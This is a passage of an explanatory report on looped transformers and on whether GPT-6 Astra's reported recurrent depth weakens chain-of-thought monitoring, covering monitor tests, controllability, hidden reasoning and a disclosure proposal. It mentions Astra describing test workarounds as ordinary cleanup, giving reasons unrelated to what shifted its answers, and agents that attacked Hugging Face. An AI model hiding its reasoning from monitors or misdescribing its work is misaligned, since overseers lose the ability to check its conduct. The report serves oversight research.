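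Loopie runs each layer twice in a row, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Its 27 layers therefore give it an effective depth of 54, less than the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. It is a mixture-of-experts model and uses about 2 billion of its parameters per token. Gao and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model that has 48 layers and 30 billion parameters. Loopie was behind at first but overtook the larger model after about 600 billion training tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

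Gao and colleagues call this comparison compute-matched, but they actually matched training time. They estimate that Loopie does about 42% more computation per token. It does this in the same time because it stores fewer layers, which frees memory for larger batches and keeps the hardware busier. This saves money for a developer who pays by the hour, but it doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues' finding that, for the same number of operations, repeated layers help less than distinct ones.

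Gao and colleagues also compared small models that ran their layers several times with models that had several times as many layers. The looped models compared best with the deeper ones when they used two loops. Gao and colleagues stress that more loops might still help when computation is plentiful at run time, or when the model can decide how many loops to use.

Higher loop counts can also make training unstable. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Beyond Twice*, found two causes in mixture-of-experts models. Every loop adds its updates to the same state, so the numbers in the state grow and later loops become erratic. Each layer also tends to choose the same experts in every loop, so later loops repeat much of the earlier work.

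The LOOM training recipe makes each update smaller as the planned loop count rises, adds the original input again at every loop, and gives each loop its own way of choosing experts. It also passes on a running average of earlier attention results. With nine loops, removing the repeated input raised perplexity from 18.6 to 26.1.

With these changes, a model with 700 million parameters did best at about five loops when each loop count used nearly the same computation. Its perplexity fell from 18.4 without looping to 16.5, but its average accuracy on other tasks rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters kept improving up to nine loops, or 135 successive layers. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 47.7%, but this comparison did not adjust for the extra computation. Two loops are therefore not a general limit, but the accuracy gains have so far been very small when computation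 is held equal.

Adding the input again is not always necessary, since Ouro trained successfully with four loops without it. But when Schwethelm and colleagues left it out of a four-loop model, the model failed to learn, with a loss of 7.4 instead of 2.8.

### Looped models that still write

Loopie was trained to reason in writing on 2 trillion tokens of worked answers and instructions, then with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues limited its answers to 32,000 tokens at first, but raised the limit to 64,000 when it cut off more than 10% of attempts. They evidently expected longer solutions to help a model that already looped.

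*LoopCoder-v2* compares two versions of its two-loop model, one of which writes out its reasoning before answering. Written reasoning raised the LiveCodeBench score by 26.9 percentage points, from 35.4% to 62.3%, while the second loop had added eight points. On two other sets of programming tasks, written reasoning added only 2.7 points. *LoopCoder-v2* concludes that loops and written reasoning strengthen each other, because written steps break up the problem and loops improve the work on each step. Both versions have two loops, so the comparison can't establish this, but it does show that the second loop didn't make written reasoning unnecessary.

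*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), a report by Shanghai AI Laboratory, provides the best evidence that changing the architecture can shorten a large model's written reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own feed-forward step, which seems to hold much of the model's knowledge. In Mobius, all the layers draw on one shared store, so a late layer can use knowledge that otherwise only an early one could. Each iteration in Mobius uses just a few layers, so we can't directly compare it with one of Ouro's four passes through its whole stack.

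The developers converted Qwen3.5-35B, a model with 35 billion parameters, and trained it on another trillion tokens before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The converted model got from question to answer nearly four times as fast, mostly because it wrote fewer tokens. Its average score on general tests was also slightly higher (67.9 against 65.1).

*Intern-S2-Mobius* gives one example in detail, a multiple-choice question about linear algebra. The original model used 2,364 tokens and Mobius used 516. Of the 1,848 tokens saved, 1,147 had repeated or rechecked the derivation, and 438 came from a shorter final answer. The two passages containing the argument shrank by only 160 tokens, from 480 to 320. In this example, Mobius mostly left out text that no later step needed, and a reader could still follow how it reached the answer.

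The report suggests that the model now does some of its reasoning internally, but notes that the mechanism isn't fully established. The extra training could also have taught it to write less. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the original architecture the same extra training and compare output lengths.

### What tokens provide besides depth

**Memory.** In the 20-layer example, every written token adds 0.17 MB to the memory available to later tokens, and a model that needs more can keep writing. Another loop stores more about the existing tokens but adds no new positions. Blank tokens are a fairly good substitute for written ones, but the model still has to process extra tokens, and people can't read what it stores there.

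Writing an intermediate result as a token makes it exact. Once a model has written "42", the next pass starts from the same embedding whether the model was 60% or 99% sure, whereas a loop passes on the uncertain state itself. If a small error in that state grew by 10% with each iteration, it would be about 17 times as large after 30 iterations. Writing a token removes such an error from the input to the next pass if the error was too small to change the token, though traces of it remain in the cache. Writing can also turn a doubtful result into a definite mistake, but the model can read the mistake later and correct it.

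Looped models have only partial substitutes for this. Smaller updates keep the state from growing out of control, and supplying the prompt again at each step keeps the question from being lost. Neither protects an intermediate result that isn't in the prompt. A loop that has settled at a fixed point resists errors, but it has stopped taking new steps. Gao and colleagues mention designs that carry a discrete state alongside the continuous one, which could help more.

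Because a model usually samples its tokens, it can produce different solutions to the same problem. Loopie's reinforcement learning depends on this. The model writes a group of solutions to each question, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong provide no training signal, so the training procedure discards them. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, a group of eight independent attempts has a 94% chance of containing both successes and failures. A model that reasoned without randomness and always gave its most probable answer would produce eight identical attempts.

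A loop could start from random noise, as Huginn's does, but different starting points may well lead to the same answer because Huginn's later state depends little on where it started. Adding noise at every iteration might work better. The training method also requires the probability of each attempt. For written tokens, this can be calculated from the model's probabilities, but a hidden state has no such probability unless the developer adds noise in a controlled way.

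A model that reasons in written tokens can fit the length of its reasoning to the problem, writing 50 tokens for one question and 50,000 for another. Loopie always runs each layer twice, and Ouro's exit gate can end its loop early but can't extend it past a fixed maximum. A loop with no fixed maximum could adapt too, if its state stayed useful over many passes and the model could tell when to stop.

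Models can learn written reasoning from textbooks, worked solutions and discussions that show intermediate steps, and ordinary training corrects a model's prediction at each step. Loopie's pretraining data included a large amount of such material, much of it written by other models. There are no similar examples of what each iteration of a loop should contain, and Zhou and Lu suspect that hidden steps are hard to learn for this reason.

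Developers can score the prediction after every loop, as Ouro's did, but the target is the same next token each time. This encourages the first loop to guess the answer rather than work out the first step. Gradually moving written steps into the forward pass would be a closer substitute, but would still require written solutions to start from.

### What could shift the balance towards loops

More efficient training would help most with high loop counts. Training works backwards through the model's computation to measure how each weight affected the result, which requires keeping the results of every loop in memory. One common shortcut works back through only the last half of the loops. In Schwethelm and colleagues' tests, it saved about 30% of the training computation per token. Using the saved computation to train on more text improved predictions for the same total computation, but φ fell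 from 0.45 to 0.38 at the totals they compared. The early loops apparently learned less, and a larger model compensated. Such a model needs less computation to train to a given quality but more to run.

LOOM trains every loop, including the early ones, by dividing the loops into groups of up to three and scoring a prediction at the end of each group. For a model with 350 million parameters and 12 loops, this cut training time from 26.1 hours to 12.6 and peak memory from 19.3 to 12.6 GiB. It also gave better results than backpropagating through all the loops, which failed badly at nine loops. He, Li and colleagues didn't measure φ, so we can't tell whether each loop became more valuable or training just became more stable.

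Connecting loops better can make each one more useful. Schwethelm and colleagues tried hyperconnections, which keep two copies of the state and learn how to mix them after each loop. This raised φ from 0.45 to 0.65, and at some budgets the model with two loops matched or beat the ordinary one. For reading comprehension, φ reached 0.94, so a repeated block was nearly as good as a new one. But they added hyperconnections only to the looped models, and an ordinary model might also benefit.

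Adaptive halting could greatly reduce compute at run time, since most of Ouro's tokens settle in the first iteration. In the earlier example, running one more loop on all 1,500 tokens took as much compute as writing 1,150 more tokens. If only one token in ten needed the loop, it would take as much as writing about 115. But tokens that stop at different depths are difficult to process together, and they leave gaps in the cache. Schwethelm and colleagues report that a scheduling method called continuous depth batching deals with these problems and gives real speed-ups. Huginn's way of filling the gaps may also lengthen its hidden chain.

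The largest change would come from a model that kept improving when its loop count was raised after training. An operator could then add hidden depth for a hard question without retraining, much as people now let a model write for longer. Small models trained on a single task can do this to some extent. Among general language models, the scaling law for Parcae, another looped model, shows the benefit of extra loops levelling off at about the average number used in training. Ouro doesn't improve past its trained depth either. Schwethelm and colleagues, who cite the Parcae result, therefore treat the loop count as something a developer fixes in advance. For now, a developer who wants a much deeper loop has to include most of that depth in training, while a model that writes can use thousands more tokens on a hard problem and only a few on an easy one.

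## Judging GPT-6 Astra from what is public

OpenAI has not published the layer or loop counts of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on September 3, 2026, so outsiders cannot calculate its depth as they can for Huginn and Ouro, whose developers published both. They have a press report, one sentence about depth from OpenAI's chief scientist, and a good deal of evidence about how the model behaves.

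### What the press reported and what OpenAI has confirmed

Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, and that this design could hide some or all of a model's reasoning. It compared OpenAI's method to Huginn's. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that OpenAI uses looping in part of the model. He says this saves computing power, but a repeated layer needs about as much computation as a new one and mainly saves memory.

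Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues didn't deny the report. According to Kahn, they complained that it had caused undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That nearly confirms that Astra loops. Sheffield and colleagues are more cautious, writing only that "some reporting suggests" it does.

Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't describe it, and none of the updates it lists up to September 29 concerns it. The card mentions "any architectural changes" without saying whether there were any. Some coverage treats the matter as settled anyway. Forkast, for instance, states as fact that Astra uses recurrent depth and that this makes its reasoning less legible.

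### What the statement about depth rules out

The closest thing to a technical figure is Pachocki's statement, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph maps a model's operations and how they depend on each other's results, so its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations.

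OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's depth either. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 has 120 layers and a width of 12,288. Sheffield and colleagues' formula then gives it a serial depth of about 10,200 at a text length of 4,096 tokens, and Astra could have up to 20,400. At that limit, Astra would be deeper than any open chain-of-thought model they counted, none of which exceeded 17,000. If GPT-4 has only 80 layers of the same width, Astra's limit is 13,600, well within the range of the open models.

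Either way, the statement rules out running a very large stack of layers dozens of times per token. Huginn at 256 iterations would have a depth of about 83,000, far above both limits.

We can infer little about the loop count from the 240-layer limit, which is twice GPT-4's depth. Some outsiders guess that Astra runs three or four loops. They assume its stack has somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4 but at least half as many, and four passes through a stack half as deep as GPT-4's would reach the limit. The guess fails if Astra loops only a small part of its stack. For example, a model could also reach 240 layers with 20 entry layers, 20 exit layers and a block of ten layers that runs 20 times.

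The statement also doesn't specify how many loops OpenAI used in training. A model trained with up to 16 loops and released with four could satisfy it. Pachocki spoke of "present frontier models", so he may not have been including research prototypes.

Pachocki's statement also leaves unclear whether his limit covers hidden state passed from one token to the next. If he meant the depth of a single forward pass, Astra could stay within the limit and still build a much longer hidden chain over many tokens, for example by sharing cache slots between iterations. If he meant the longest path between readable tokens, his statement rules out such a chain.

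For oversight, it is more useful to compare Astra with the models that came just before it, because those are the models whose chains of thought people had experience monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best earlier models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, or even four times as deep if the predecessor had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth. At the rate depth has grown in open models, tripling it would take about five and a half years.

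### Why equal depth raises the same question

OpenAI's defence rests on the idea that total depth is what matters, whether or not the layers are looped. If a harmful plan needs 1,000 successive layers of work, a 60-layer stack that runs twice has to write down intermediate results, just as an ordinary 120-layer model does. The looped model may even get less done, because it has only 60 different layers.

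Developers have been making models deeper for years. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and hardly anyone described the increase as a threat to monitoring. Another company could release an ordinary model with as many successive layers as Astra, and outsiders wouldn't know.

This seems right as far as it goes. If a looped model has the same depth as an ordinary one and passes no extra state between tokens, there is no obvious reason to trust its written reasoning less. But if doubling or tripling the depth of an ordinary model would be worrying, it is just as worrying in a looped one. The history of adding layers is no reason to ignore such an increase, because people may not have been paying attention.

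### What happened to monitorability

Whatever the architecture, Astra's written reasoning is less useful to a monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI tested this by having Astra perform tasks and a second model, the monitor, try to answer questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI added a hint to the prompt, and the monitor had to work out whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

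The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when it was given only the chain of thought and when it was given everything. It did better on Astra when it was given only actions and outputs, though OpenAI attributes some of that gain to flaws in the tests.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but it remained in two others. In one of those two, a set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change.

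Wording was also a small factor. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's output tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol's more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra, and the card includes its results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on mathematics without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
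| Chains of thought of 750–1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about their form or content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that followed such an instruction (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |

The first row matters most to whether Astra needs to reason in writing. The problems Astra can solve in a single forward pass would take a person more than eight times as long as those Sol can solve that way. The Institute warns that this figure may be too high if Astra's training data included some of the problems or close variants. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought, including tasks that require an immediate number, which leaves no room to reason in the answer.

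The other two rows measure controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI wants controllability to be low, because reasoning that a model can't easily shape is better evidence of what it is doing. Controllability isn't necessarily related to depth, though a model that can reason internally has more freedom over what it writes.

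Astra still needs written reasoning for harder work. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens and asked it to solve them unnoticed during a programming task. When Astra solved them, a monitor with full access always detected that it was working on mathematics. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that it can probably hide only tasks that need little reasoning.

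The system card describes Astra as having a "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". Korbak and colleagues distinguished these as two reasons a model might write out its reasoning. The shorter chains of thought could reflect a weaker propensity, but the longer time horizon is evidence that writing has become less necessary.

### What Astra leaves out of its reasoning

OpenAI doesn't show users Astra's raw chain of thought. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) had Astra and three other closed models write out their working where researchers could read it. On 80 competition mathematics problems, Astra got 93.8% right this way and 97.5% with its usual hidden reasoning.

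Luo and colleagues first tried the method on two open models with visible chains of thought, to check whether such text resembles real reasoning. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 30.5% without reasoning, 70.0% with its normal chain of thought and 73.3% with the new method. The text was also broadly similar to the normal chain of thought in its wording and its mix of activities, such as planning and checking. For the closed models, Luo and colleagues can't tell whether the text matches what the model does internally.

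They then turned each solution into a tree, adding a node whenever the model started another piece of reasoning or returned to an earlier stage. The table gives medians for the mathematics problems. Width is the largest number of nodes at any stage, and depth is the furthest stage the solution reached.

| Model | Nodes | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12 | 11 |
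| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 | 28.5 | 13 |

Astra went through as many stages as Sol but used less than half the nodes, because it tried fewer alternatives and went back less often. This part of the saving doesn't require extra hidden reasoning, since a model that picks a good approach at the start has no failed attempts to write down.

Astra also skipped small steps. To check that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161, it wrote only the numbers and "yes", while Sol wrote out the multiplication. In a chemistry problem, it added up the electrons without first writing down how many each element contributes. In both cases, some work does seem to have moved into the forward pass. But a multiplication or a remembered fact shouldn't need many layers, so these examples don't require an unusually deep model.

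Luo and colleagues switched off the other models' normal reasoning, but Astra's can't be switched off, so they used its lowest setting. Astra may have written some of its reasoning in the hidden chain of thought, where they couldn't see it, which would make its reasoning look shorter than it is.

Compact reasoning is also harder for weaker models to use. When Luo and colleagues gave other models Astra's working without its final answer, strong models did almost as well as Astra. Weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less from Astra's working than from Sol's or Opus's, and sometimes gave a wrong answer when the right one was in the text. This could matter for oversight if a company uses a smaller model as a monitor, although using an argument to solve a problem is different from noticing misbehaviour in it.

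People can still mostly read Astra's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and contained more unclear phrases. The institute expects that someone who knew the context would understand some of these phrases, but not all.

### Whether greater depth explains the decline

Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the decline is unclear, but they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. A rough calculation supports this view. Researchers who measured time horizons without written reasoning on open models estimated that each doubling of the horizon is associated with 1.3 times as many layers. Astra's horizon is 8.6 times Sol's, a little over three doublings, which would correspond to about 2.3 times as many layers. That is within the twofold to threefold increase that Sheffield and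 colleagues consider possible.

The match may well be a coincidence. The researchers aren't confident in the figure of 1.3, and open models with more layers usually differ in size and training too. Repeating a layer also tends to help less than adding a new one. The calculation shows that greater depth could have a large enough effect to explain the longer horizon, but it doesn't show that Astra is deeper than Sol.

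Pachocki, by contrast, expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", as Kahn reports. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability. Controllability increased particularly during reinforcement learning, when a model's architecture normally stays the same. This suggests that training contributed a lot to the increase, though a deeper model might learn more from the same training.

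OpenAI's assurance covers only controllability. In the card, OpenAI makes no similar claim about the shorter chains of thought or the new ability to answer without one. OpenAI also reports that controllability rose together with that ability. It doesn't publish the comparison behind its confidence, so nobody outside the company can check it.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka asks whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning and offers a simpler explanation. He argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer written reasoning tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol for similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret. 华尔街见闻 published a Chinese translation of the article with an editors' summary, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

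Raschka's explanation fits the narrower trees that Luo and colleagues found. It fits the gain in time horizon less well, because a model that answers immediately has no written mistakes to avoid. Some of that gain must come from Astra doing more inside a forward pass or remembering more, and better training could produce both without added layers.

Several of these causes probably contributed. To separate them, OpenAI would have to train two models with the same data and methods, one as deep as Sol and the other as deep as Astra, and compare how well they do without writing out their reasoning. If Astra loops, running it with fewer loops would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret because a model often does badly at a loop count it wasn't trained for.

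### The dispute over precedent

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an organisation that works on safety standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed "one of the few redlines" AI companies have. Pachocki had not yet given any figure for depth. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that looping was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

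OpenAI says it still depends on this kind of monitoring. On the day of The Information's report, OpenAI announced that it would deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow how a model reasons. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has also said he fears a race towards more recurrence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, made his case to Pachocki on the assumption that OpenAI itself might go no further.

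Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, also suggested that OpenAI might have trained Astra with many loops and then limited the number for release. If so, the company could later raise the loop count under competitive pressure, with little effort and no visible change to the model. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, since making it deeper means adding layers and training them.

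The best reason to treat a looped model differently from an ordinary one of the same depth is that its loop count could be raised after release. How much this matters depends on whether extra loops would help. Among the open models, Ouro gets worse beyond its trained depth, and Huginn's scores without written reasoning hardly change after eight iterations. If Astra is like them, raising its loop count after release would achieve little. But if OpenAI trained it at higher loop counts, the evidence from models trained at lower ones doesn't apply.

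The fear that companies will train ever deeper loops also needs some qualification, because the larger looped models that came after Huginn mostly use two to four loops, which seems to be enough for their developers' purposes. A better training method could change that, and a successful flagship model would give other companies a reason to look for such a method.

Pachocki said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models, according to 华尔街见闻. Competitors who wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning might feel free to do the same. If so, more precise information about Astra would help OpenAI's case as well as its critics'.

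### Redwood's disclosure proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) mainly recommended that AI companies publish regular reports on opaque serial depth and that outside evaluators verify them. The evaluators could do this without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to tell them if the company's figures were wrong.

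The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. They would give the greatest depth in regular use and the depth of typical models. Companies could express these as multiples of an open model's depth. For instance, OpenAI might say that Astra is three times as deep as Gemma 3 27B, as measured by a published method. Anyone could calculate a number from that, but not from a comparison with GPT-4.

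Redwood Research also suggests tracking how well models perform without a chain of thought as their overall capability grows. If a new architecture improved that performance much faster than the usual trend, it would probably be moving reasoning out of the text. For Astra, this comparison could show whether the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is larger than we should expect from a generally stronger model.

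Companies would also test monitorability and let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. The tests should include attempts to train a model to reason without showing it, because a model may write out its reasoning by habit even if it doesn't need to. Comparing results across architectures would bear directly on Pachocki's disagreement with Sheffield and colleagues.

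Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, explaining how it identifies them, what evidence would persuade it that one is safe to use, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing and staff goes into these architectures, which would give outsiders some warning before a much deeper model appeared.

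Reports like these would settle most of what Pachocki's sentence leaves open. They would show how deep Astra is, whether OpenAI has deeper prototypes, and, if they used Redwood's definition of depth, whether hidden state passes between tokens. They might not reveal a higher loop count that OpenAI used only in training. Depth alone also wouldn't show how much of that depth Astra uses, which is why Redwood asks for behavioural tests as well.

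Depth is also a poor measure of hidden communication between models, because one agent could pass parts of its KV cache to another while adding little to the longest path. Redwood therefore wants companies to describe how their agents communicate and whether they store shared memories in a form people can't read. It acknowledges that its proposed disclosures would reveal some trade secrets, but argues that the public interest in knowing how companies make these trade-offs justifies them.
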